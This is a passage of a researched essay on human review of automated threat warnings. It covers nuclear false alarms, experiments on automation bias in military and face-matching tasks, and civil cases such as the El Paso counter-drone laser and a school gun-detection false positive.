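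Petrov's account is the strongest case for individual judgement, although it is also the least well documented. Forden suggests that Soviet commanders may have been reluctant to start a war on data from a new system, which would imply that they knew about the alarm. Even if Petrov alone kept the alarm from reaching his superiors, nobody can know whether they would have launched. They would still have had some minutes in which radar could confirm or refute the warning. However, documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike in 1983, which might have made them more willing to believe the warning.

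### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

The radar that set off the 1995 alarm had detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Andøya, an island off Norway, to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles (1,500 kilometres). To Russian radar crews, its flight resembled that of a US Trident missile sent to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Forden mentions that the launch side had given notice beforehand, but this evidently did not prevent the alarm.

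President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football", a device for consulting his military advisers, for the first time. Forden is fairly confident that its display showed no massive attack, because Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields around the clock. He infers this from what the satellites could do and cites no record of what Yeltsin saw. The rocket also flew away from Russia. Nobody is known to have vetoed a launch order, and Yeltsin and his advisers may never have come close to giving one. This evidence does not establish Forden's claim that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. He estimates that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes.

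### What helped people reject the warnings

Separate sensors mattered most in the two American cases and probably in 1995. Like the operators on USS Sides, the American officers had evidence that did not come from the source of the error. They could consult it immediately, so a few minutes were enough to check the warnings. The second Patriot battery that reported a missile before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 had no such evidence.

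An implausible pattern helped people recognise the false warnings in 1980 and, by Petrov's account, in 1983. This safeguard is less dependable because it works only if the fault produces something odd. The test attack of 1979 was designed to look real. Forden thinks that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles in 1983 if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launch detections instead of a handful.

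In all the American alarms, a nuclear launch also required an explicit order, so it would not have gone ahead by default. If a launch had instead gone ahead unless someone vetoed it within five minutes, the conference of November 1979 might have reached the right answer too late. Some preparatory steps required much less authorisation, which is why fighters took off and bombers started their engines.

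### How reliable people were

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly recognised the data as false and many more steps were needed after starting the bombers' engines before an attack could happen. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, GAO, said the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' view seems more accurate for a nuclear launch, and GAO's for the preparatory steps.

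The success rate is difficult to estimate. None of the four threat assessment conferences led to a mistaken launch, but if they were independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would still be just over 50%. If all 147 conferences about possible threats count as trials, the limit falls to about 2%, although most of those alarms were presumably much easier to dismiss.

Even the lower figure may be too optimistic, because only survivors can record false alarms. If a false alarm had caused a full nuclear exchange, few people would be left to compile a list of alarms, and perhaps nobody would know that a fault had started the war. The available record would therefore look much the same whether people were very reliable or the world had been lucky.

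It also contains no real attacks, so an officer who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would have been right every time. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers busy tracing stray data could have recognised an attack that followed it. Petrov's reasoning could also have led him to dismiss a real attack, since an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at leaders or radars, as Russian radar crews feared in 1995.

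Procedure also helped greatly in the American cases. The system gave officers direct sensor data and the conferences made them compare what they knew, so they did not have to guess that a display was wrong. Judgement played a larger part in a lesser-known alarm on 3 October 1979. According to Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, one of three radars on the west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a conference with Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general, but the officers there stopped to consider it first.

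Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or political tension had been higher. In March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. Had this happened during the test attack four months earlier, the sensors would have detected real launches. Officers could still have noticed that the sensors showed four missiles rather than hundreds, but they could no longer have relied on the absence of any detected launches.

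Sagan also criticises officials for blaming a tape or a 46-cent chip instead of the design of the whole system. Later experience supports him. NORAD moved its software tests to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, and changed its message format, which should prevent those particular errors, but GAO reported in 1985 that false events had continued.

### Why governments want a fast response

Supporters of launching on warning argue that it deters a first strike. If a country waits, a surprise attack might destroy its land-based missiles in their silos and kill the people who could order retaliation. An enemy has less to gain from striking first if it believes those missiles will launch before its own arrive. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that part of the appeal was that Moscow could not be sure the United States would wait.

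Delegating launch authority is meant to allow retaliation even if a country's leaders are killed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for use if commanders lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons had exploded. A few officers in a bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. Such a system might make a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who expect retaliation to follow their deaths can wait for better evidence of an attack. But the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was uneasy that Perimeter combined so much automation with so few people. The crew might also be cut off from the sensors and commanders that could correct a mistake.

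Odom objected to fast launches in 1979 because he thought that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that US missiles were under attack, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. A retaliatory missile cannot stop a weapon already in flight, as an interceptor can, so the firing threshold for an air defence missile does not carry over to retaliation.

Wright replies that the United States could still deter Russia after losing all 450 of its land-based missiles. In 2015, he calculated that about 1,050 warheads would remain on submarines, down from a total of 1,500 before the attack. He considers it absurd that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. His argument is persuasive for a country whose submarines can survive and still receive orders, but weaker for one that has few submarines or whose command posts might all be destroyed in the first minutes.

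There is still a good case for quick, reversible steps to protect commanders and aircraft, but these steps carry their own risk. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect American preparations and respond in kind. A US official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Commitments on human control

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement with no means of verification, and it did not legally bind Biden's successor, who took office two months later.

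The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, makes it policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The provision remained law after the change of president in 2025, but it is a statement of policy and lacks the detail of an operating rule.

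Both commitments would rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but neither specifies what evidence the person deciding must see. A president who had only NORAD's display in November 1979 would have had full control over the decision but no way to tell that the attack it showed was a test.

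## Experiments on people who approve a machine's identification

Experiments can supply the error rates that accident and near-miss records lack, because researchers know what each object is and control how often the machine errs. But the participants are mostly students or paid volunteers, and they are not under attack.

An operator with a fallible aid can make three kinds of error. On the imaginary ship, the operator might accept a false missile label (an error of commission) or overlook a real missile because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission). Both are forms of automation bias. The operator might also reject a correct warning, which researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion. An overall accuracy score combines all three errors, so it may not show that more sceptical operators shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but let more missiles through.

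### Cadets and civilians who identified aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own side's or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time, at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

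In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the trials with AI advice and cadets in 3.9%. The advice was correct in half of those trials, so these rates understate how often wrong advice misled people. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18% for civilians and 8% for cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

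Even these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the bad advice. In practice rounds, civilians were right 52% of the time and cadets 77%. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, civilians abandoned roughly a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and cadets about a tenth.

A practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stand by an answer. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI help explain the cadets' better results. That is plausible, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart.

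The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in 44% to 45% of trials, but this figure is a poor measure of how often people reject a correct warning. The number of trials suggests that the calculation covers every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the person's first answer already matched it. Someone who answered correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

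The crew of the Vincennes misread or overlooked correct data about the airliner, but they had no "airliner" label to reject. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless cite the incident as algorithm aversion, on the grounds that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected that identification.

The civilian figures come from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study the effect of knowing about AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

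The curve shows how often people changed their answers, including changes from wrong to right, so it does not directly measure automation bias. Its upper end is also based on only the 25 respondents who answered both questions about AI correctly. In the later comparison with cadets, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. That does not refute the earlier result, because the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve that does both.

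### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred much more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

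In the first experiment, with 135 participants from a university, people reversed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so 67% of the time. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Accuracy in the first experiment was 72% before the robot's advice and 54% after it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. Results were similar whether the robot had a human face and voice or was a plain machine that displayed text.

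Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and remark that one might have expected participants to notice that the robot was unreliable. But participants had little chance to notice, because nobody told them which answers were right, and a robot exactly as accurate as they were would have disagreed with them in about five of the 12 trials, compared with six for the random one. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and given that belief, they were reasonable to follow it. The experiment shows how readily people form such a belief without evidence, even about a robot that introduces itself as fallible.

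Extra time would probably not have helped, because participants could already look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked. The image held no further clue to the missing symbol, so they could check the robot's answer only against their memory. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it (66 out of 100) than those who deferred to the robot (49).

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man and could keep examining the evidence. They received advice from a real face recognition program that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 people sometimes had to answer first and saw the program's answer only if it differed from theirs. When the program was wrong and they were right, they gave up their answer in 16% of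 cases.

The table shows how often people in each experiment abandoned a right answer after wrong advice. The first three figures are estimates from published totals.

| Participants | Evidence they could check | Share of advice that was wrong | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | A guide to aircraft shapes | About 50% | About 11% |
| 702 civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | The same guide | About 50% | About 35% |
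| 135 people at a university (Holbrook and colleagues) | Only their memory | About 50% | About 53% |
| 86 people online (Kokje and colleagues) | Both photographs | 7.5% | 16% |

The tasks differ too much for a precise ranking, but people deferred most when they were least able to check the advice. The civilians who judged aircraft had a guide but apparently could not use it well, and they deferred about three times as often as the cadets.

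### Soldiers with combat identification aids

In a 2001 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At all three levels of accuracy, they wrongly relied on the aid more often (27% on average) than they wrongly ignored it (13%).

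Even so, when an aid is accurate, people can make more errors by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. If the two rates are shares of the aid's wrong and right answers, people using an aid that is right for 90 of 100 slides would accept about three of its ten errors and reject about 12 of its 90 correct answers. If the aid were right for only 60, they would accept about 11 errors and reject about eight correct answers. An army that hears mostly about accepted errors, because these kill its own soldiers, may not notice how often its crews ignore good warnings.

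One response is to tell soldiers how reliable the aid is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in 2009 with a simulated rifle sight that interrogated transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets, a small-scale version of IFF. Participants who knew the aid's reliability relied on it more appropriately. Later experiments with displays of this kind have had mixed results, and in some, people still did not trust or use the aid as its accuracy warranted.

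An aid can also be more reliable at detecting some people than others. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers looked for human figures in a virtual environment, by day and at night. The aid highlighted figures without identifying them, but in some conditions it was more likely to highlight enemies, and in others friends. It helped the soldiers find people, especially in the dark. But how readily they called a highlighted figure hostile also varied with the aid's bias, so they were using the highlighting to judge whose side a person was on, although it meant only that someone was there.

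Justin Hollands, a Canadian defence researcher, told Motherboard for its article *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* that participants who knew about the aid's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Doing so is sensible on average, but dangerous for the occasional friendly soldier whom the aid highlights. Telling operators about the bias brings their threshold for identifying a target closer to the odds, but gives them no more evidence about the person they are aiming at.

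*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested 12 soldiers with M16 rifles, who had to decide whether to shoot at targets that could be friendly or enemy. The identification system caused no practical increase in reaction time, and its reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets the soldiers missed. With so few soldiers, however, the study could easily have failed to detect a real effect on missed targets.

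### Long watches with few threats

Most experiments last minutes and present a target every few seconds, whereas a real watch can pass without a single threat. On a watch like that, attention tends to drift because the work is monotonous, and it drifts faster if the operator is short of sleep. People also tend to search for less time when they rarely find anything, so they stop looking too soon.

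When an aid marks possible targets, the operator may find the marked object and stop searching, an effect known as satisfaction of search, or may assume that an unmarked area is empty. Both lead to errors of omission, which Kahn and colleagues could not measure because every participant had to answer before seeing any advice. If false alarms are frequent, however, operators start to ignore the aid even when it is right.

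Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty personnel trained to look for threats on the sea floor. The personnel searched sonar images in four sessions of up to three hours each, over about 24 hours without sleep. In three sessions, an aid circled possible targets and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates that are secret but similar to those of systems in service.

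The operators detected targets about as accurately at the end of the night as at the start, as long as they had the aid. But their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the aid less, although its performance had not changed. In real missions, commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. An approving officer who asks a tired operator "How sure are you?" may therefore get a less useful answer, even if the operator detects targets as well as before.

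This study's task is the closest here to its participants' real work, but the results do not show that the aid protected them against fatigue. Everyone did the unaided session in the morning or early evening, when they were alert, so the study did not measure how tired operators perform without the aid. It was still a better test of fatigue than of how operators perform when targets are rare, because each set of images contained five objects of the main target type and five of other types. Smith and colleagues note that real operators can inspect a whole data set without finding any.

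Patriot crews also had long, uneventful watches, but less chance to recover from a lapse in attention. The sonar operators could go back over an image and change their answers, but an air defence operator who has had one must judge a sudden alarm within seconds, perhaps without having followed the track that caused it.

### Remedies and their costs

The usual recommendation is to let people judge for themselves before they see the machine's advice. Kokje and colleagues tested three changes to how people receive advice, comparing each with showing the same advice or score on the screen from the start.

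| Change | Effect on errors | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then see the program's answer only if it differs | Less wrong advice accepted and less right advice rejected, but more of the program's errors went unchallenged | A second decision on about 15% of pairs |
| See the program's answer only on request | No significant change in overall accuracy | A request on 27% of pairs |
| See a similarity score only on request, in addition to the program's answer | No significant change in overall accuracy | A request on 13% of pairs |

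More of the program's errors got through when people had to answer first (38%) than when its answer was on the screen from the start (28%). Each figure is based on about 260 trials in which the program was wrong. Answering first did make people harder to mislead. They switched to a wrong answer in only 0.9% of all trials, whereas they accepted wrong advice in 2.1% when they saw the program's answer from the start. But in another 1.9% of trials, people who answered first made the same mistake as the program by themselves, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

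People working alone misjudged 11% of the pairs that the program got right but 26% of those it got wrong, presumably because some pairs of photographs are hard for both. An independent reviewer who has never seen the machine's answer can therefore still be least accurate on the pairs the machine gets wrong. In the earlier formula for approval, *b*, the share of errors that gets past a person who really checks, would then be about 0.26 instead of 0.11.

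Answering first also reduced the rejection of correct advice, from 5.6% of all trials to 4.0%. In the earlier example of nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, a wrong shot kills 10 people and a missed missile kills 30. An officer with the error rates of the people who answered first would save about 12 lives by stopping wrong shots and lose about 12 by refusing right ones. With the machine's advice visible from the start, the officer would save about 14 and lose about 16. If a missed missile killed 1,000 people, either kind of check would lead to hundreds of deaths. Missile crews will not have the error rates of online volunteers comparing faces, but the example shows why a remedy needs testing on real threats as well as false ones.

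A second decision on 15% of cases adds little to the average workload, but all the extra time is spent on the disputed cases. A crew has time for a second decision when a drone takes 400 seconds to arrive, but would not in the earlier example of a fast missile, where a person had about four seconds to judge the track. The crew could still make its first judgement sooner, while the track is outside firing range, and record it before the system displays a label.

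Giving people the program's advice only on request failed for a different reason. People asked for advice when they were unsure and then tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the program's errors but lost the benefit of its correct answers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The similarity scores did not help either. People who asked for a score already doubted the program and were less likely to follow its advice, even when it was right.

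The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a claim that told them nothing about its accuracy. In an earlier face-matching study cited by Kokje and colleagues, people also followed a program more when the researchers claimed a higher accuracy for it, although its real accuracy had not changed. A reliability figure therefore helps only if it is true for the conditions in which the crew is working.

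Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but the reported results combined several measures, so it is hard to tell which worked. Their own participants had unlimited time and still deferred to the machine. A delay is most likely to help when it lets the operator get new information, such as a radio call or another sensor's reading, but a missile travelling at 300 metres a second gets closer while the operator waits.

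None of the experiments described here measured the effect of making the operator state a reason or of adding a second human reviewer. Having to state a reason might make an operator look at the track's speed or height, but the rule would have to demand evidence other than the label, since an operator could otherwise answer "the system labelled it a missile". Telling a second reviewer to disregard the first answer is not enough, because in another face-matching study cited by Kokje and colleagues, the program's judgements influenced participants even when they had been told to ignore them. A more promising approach is to have a person and a program score the same pair of faces separately and then combine the scores. In one test, a single trained face examiner and an algorithm made no errors when researchers combined their judgements this way.

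The evidence for training with unexpected faults is mostly indirect. A review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That supports the Defense Science Board's call for Patriot crews to train on surprises. But the choice of faults matters, because in other research, operators who saw an aid fail on easy targets relied on it less, even though it was perfect on difficult ones. Training on absurd errors might therefore teach crews to dismiss correct warnings. Plausible errors, such as a descending jet that looks like a missile, would require crews to learn what to check.

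### Volunteers and crews in danger

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that wrong AI predictions sharply reduced accuracy in face matching, but notes that its participants lost nothing by being wrong. People with so little at stake may agree with a machine to save effort. A crew that could kill pilots on its own side has much more reason to check, so experiments of this kind may overstate how readily crews defer to a machine.

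Experienced professionals also defer to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a similar finding about trained fingerprint examiners, who spent more time on whichever print appeared at the top of a computer's list, although the researchers had shuffled the order.

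People's own accounts of their deference are weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, many participants who received a robot's advice said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following the advice blindly. But someone who has absorbed a machine's answer may sincerely believe that the judgement was their own. In another face-matching study, participants said they trusted an AI more than another person but performed about the same with either.

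Participants in both of Holbrook's experiments were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that even pretending to kill made them hesitate. Danger could push an air defence crew the other way, because a crew that expects a missile to hit its own position has a strong reason to err towards "enemy". Kahn and colleagues gave their cadets a time limit but no threat, so the cadets' good results do not show how they would react to a symbol heading straight for them.

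The frequency of errors also differs. Advice that is wrong half the time gives people repeated chances to become suspicious, although Holbrook's participants mostly did not. A Patriot crew might see hundreds of correct labels before the first dangerous error. If consistent accuracy makes people more likely to defer to a machine, as the earlier review suggests, experiments with very unreliable aids could underestimate how readily such a crew would accept that error.

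Nearly all these participants also worked alone and could change an answer without contradicting anyone. On the Gettysburg, an operator who doubted the missile label would have had to challenge the captain, who was about to fire.

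## Civil cases from counter-drone lasers to antivirus software

An air defence crew may have only seconds to act on doubts about a target's label. Civil users of similar technology often have minutes, yet harmless objects still trigger armed or damaging responses. In several recent cases, somebody knew that the object was harmless, or could easily have found out, but the person who acted did not know.

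### A laser and a party balloon at El Paso

In the second week of February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers near Fort Bliss, an Army base at El Paso, Texas, fired a military laser at an object they took for a Mexican drug cartel's drone. According to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an official not authorised to speak publicly said the object now appeared to have been a Mylar party balloon.

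Late on 10 February the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages US civil airspace, ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso below 18,000 feet, but lifted the order after nearly eight hours. By then airlines had cancelled seven departures and seven arrivals, according to ASIS International's *Confusion Reigned in Hours-Long Shutdown of Air Space Over El Paso*, and medical evacuation flights had diverted to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

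Sources quoted in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) traced the closure to a dispute over the weapon's safety. A laser beam that misses its target keeps going and can endanger an aircraft beyond it. The FAA and the Pentagon were due to discuss this risk on 20 February, and the closure would have ended the day after. A link between the dates would explain why the FAA chose ten days, but ASIS International treats it as speculation.

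The government gave a different account. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote that the FAA and the military had acted swiftly against a cartel drone incursion and that the threat was over. An administration official told reporters that the military had disabled cartel drones, but offered no evidence. In a third version, reported in an Associated Press story that Michigan Public carried as *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), the laser hit nothing.

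The balloon account has the most support. Multiple sources quoted in CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers* said the laser had brought down at least one party balloon, and sources gave NPR and ABC News similar accounts. But the sources are unnamed, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet. Footage from the laser's camera would probably settle the matter.

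A guest on the radio programme Texas Standard doubted that anyone could have mistaken a balloon for a drone, because the weapon's optics are so good. The guest also relayed the Army's defence that adversaries sometimes use Mylar balloons as decoys or to carry drugs. If the officers knew they were shooting at a balloon, they classified it correctly and may have misjudged only whose it was. According to most accounts, however, CBP believed it was firing at a drone.

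A drone was a reasonable first guess, because a homeland security official had told Congress that sensors detected about 148 a day within 500 metres of the border. But according to an expert quoted by CBS News, the cartels had used drones inside the United States mainly for surveillance and smuggling, and had not used armed ones there. Letting one more surveillance drone go would have done little harm, so the officers had good reason to keep watching until they were sure.

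### Who could authorise the shot

An official told ABC News that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth agreed to let CBP use the laser, which counts as pre-authorisation. Less is known about who approved the individual shot, or whether anyone other than the operator had to approve it.

Two sections of the U.S. Code share the title *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. The military's section lets the defense secretary authorise military personnel, the department's civilian employees and its contractors to act against a drone that threatens certain facilities. They may track it, warn its operator, jam it, seize it or use "reasonable force" to destroy it. The section for homeland security officers required a "credible threat" in the text that stood before the defence act of December 2025.

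Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon official, defended the El Paso operation at a Senate hearing on 26 February. Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026) quotes him arguing that the law requires the military to coordinate with the FAA but not to get its approval. He said the two agencies had shared technical data for 14 months and the Pentagon had told the FAA before the laser fired. Senator Tim Kaine replied that, according to press reports, the FAA had received only minutes' notice.

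Ditlevson was right about approval, since the statute gives the FAA no veto over a shot or a weapon. But it does require the Pentagon to coordinate before it issues guidance or otherwise uses its counter-drone powers in a way that might affect aviation safety. If the transportation secretary objects, the two departments must consult on how to reduce the danger. Notice a few minutes before firing leaves no time for that consultation. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data the agency needed for a safety assessment, according to Duckworth (2026), a senator's request for an investigation. The FAA had no power to stop the laser, but it kept aircraft away from it.

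Duckworth also argues that the same law requires a "risk-based assessment" of the airspace before anyone uses these powers. The phrase appears in the statute as part of the process for choosing which facilities to protect, so the statute does not clearly require a new assessment for each weapon or shot. Ditlevson's defence also has a gap, because the military's law covers people who work for the Pentagon, whereas CBP belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and probably needed authority under the other law.

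The rules for soldiers had recently become looser. Guidance that Hegseth signed on 8 December 2025 let base commanders act beyond the fence line and judge threats by the "totality of circumstances". It also counts unauthorised surveillance of a protected site as a threat in itself, according to the Department of War's summary, *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*. The department's fact sheet, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, explains that the department avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" because it trusted its commanders. Commanders had 60 days, until 6 February, to write local procedures.

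One argument for giving commanders more freedom was an inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed to drones, cited in an article on the website of Air University, an Air Force college. Clearer authority would solve that problem, but it did not require vague criteria. A commander who may shoot based on the totality of circumstances also still relies on others to report those circumstances.

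### The government drone over Fort Hancock

About two weeks after the El Paso closure, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles to the south-east. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA called the aircraft "seemingly threatening" and said it was flying in military airspace (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*). They did not mention whose drone it was, which members of Congress disclosed.

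According to a preliminary internal report, the soldiers treated the drone as unknown because CBP had not told the military about the flight. An unnamed official described the report to the New York Times, and FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* summarises it. Senator Maria Cantwell gives the same cause in a letter to the agencies, written after a classified briefing and published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

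The soldiers seem to have correctly classified the object as a drone but wrongly identified it as a threat. A phone call could have prevented this error, though better optics might not have. The counter-drone law requires military guidance to give "all due consideration" to identifying or warning a drone's operator first, when practicable, unless this would put people in danger. This drone's operator worked for another part of the same government, on the same stretch of border.

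Cantwell wrote that at the briefing on 4 March, agency leaders had acknowledged serious failures. Two weeks earlier, Larsen, Thompson and Smith (2026), three senior House Democrats, had asked for a briefing because accounts of the El Paso closure conflicted. On 13 March, Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments for a joint investigation. The inspectors general do not appear to have published any findings.

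### What the laser's safety shut-off protects

The agencies concentrated on the danger to other aircraft. On 7 and 8 March they tested the Army's laser at White Sands in New Mexico. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) quotes a military statement saying the tests were meant to address "FAA safety concerns". Testers fired the laser for several seconds from its maximum effective range at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the laser would block the shot.

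DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also describes an unplanned test, in which the laser shut itself down. The testers were puzzled until they found that it had picked up the signal of an airliner miles away, approaching Albuquerque. A colonel on the counter-drone task force said "you almost have to force it to fire".

The two agencies signed a safety agreement on 10 April. The FAA (2026) announced that the laser had proper controls and posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft, but the task force declined to give DefenseScoop the agreement's text. Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on anti-drone laser system near Mexico* that, on the same day, the FAA warned pilots within five nautical miles of the border to broadcast their position or risk being "impacted" by counter-drone technology.

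The shut-off is a safeguard because it can block a shot that a person has approved. But in the tests it responded to aircraft that broadcast a signal, so like IFF it cannot protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed. A balloon has no transponder, and the CBP drone would have been safe only if it was broadcasting a signal that the laser recognised. The test results help show whether the laser will hit a bystander, but they provide little evidence about whether its target is a threat.

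The military began using the laser regularly in late summer. *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (Corpi, 2026) reports that the laser disabled three drones in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 and 26 August. *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (CBS News, 2026) puts the count at 11 by 7 September. It also reports that military officials said drone activity there had fallen by about 75% and that they coordinated regularly with the FAA. Those figures suggest that the laser deters drone pilots. Working out how often it hits the right target would require knowing how many of the 11 drones the military recovered and traced to an owner.

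More people will soon have to make the same judgement. The defence act of December 2025 extended counter-drone powers to some state and local police, provided they have training. Cantwell points out that Congress also ordered rules on that training, so that operators learn to identify a drone threat. At Fort Hancock, though, the soldiers lacked another agency's flight plan, which training could not have given them.

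### A snack bag at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had just eaten a bag of Doritos. Omnilert software that searches the school's camera footage for guns flagged him as armed. Police arrived with weapons drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him, searched him and found no gun.

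The alert passed through several people on its way to the police:

1. The software flagged an image at about 7 p.m.
2. Omnilert's reviewers looked at it and sent it to the school system's safety team within seconds.
3. The safety team found no weapon and cancelled the alert.
4. The principal, who had also received the alert but did not realise that it had been cancelled, contacted the school's police officer.
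5. That officer called the local precinct for support.

Human review therefore worked at the third step, where the safety team looked at the evidence, concluded that the detection was wrong and cancelled the alert. But the cancellation only changed the alert's status in the software. The warning had already reached the principal, and it spread from there by word of mouth. The officers who responded were acting on a colleague's report and had no reason to suspect that the school system had already dismissed it.

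Omnilert acknowledged a false positive but said that the process had functioned as intended. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said much the same, arguing that the program is meant to raise an alert for people to check. That is a fair description of the software, but it is hard to accept as a description of the whole arrangement, since the check was meant to keep armed police away from an unarmed student.

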